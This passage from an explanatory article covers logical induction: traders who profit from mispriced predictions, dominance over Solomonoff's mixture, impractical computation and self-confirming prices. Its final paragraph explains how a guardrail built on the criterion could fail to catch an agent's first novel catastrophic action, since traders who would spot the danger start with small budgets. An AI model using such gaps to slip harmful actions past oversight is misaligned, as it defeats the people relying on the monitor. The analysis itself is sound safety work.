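| A fair coin's heads priced at 75 cents over long runs | Sell heads, for an average gain of 25 cents a flip |
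| A breakdown priced at a millionth of a dollar when it happens one day in a thousand | Buy a share every day, paying a tenth of a cent per thousand days and receiving about $1 |

This doesn't require any hypothesis about coins or buses to be true, because a trader only has to detect one mistake and needn't model anything else. The prices still end up reflecting at least as much information as Solomonoff's mixture, M. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities the market approaches in the limit dominate M, meaning that they never fall below a fixed fraction of M's.

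The method is computable but far too slow to use, because it searches through possible prices by brute force. Its guarantees are also about the long run, with no deadline by which an error must disappear.

The criterion also doesn't determine which self-confirming prediction results. If the depositors in the bank example follow the market price, 10, 60 and 90 cents are all correct prices for shares in a run, and no trader can profit at any of them.

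A guardrail that met the criterion could still fail when an agent first proposes a new kind of catastrophic action. Traders start with limited budgets and correct a price by repeatedly profiting from the same mistake, so those who would recognise the danger may have too little money to move the price.
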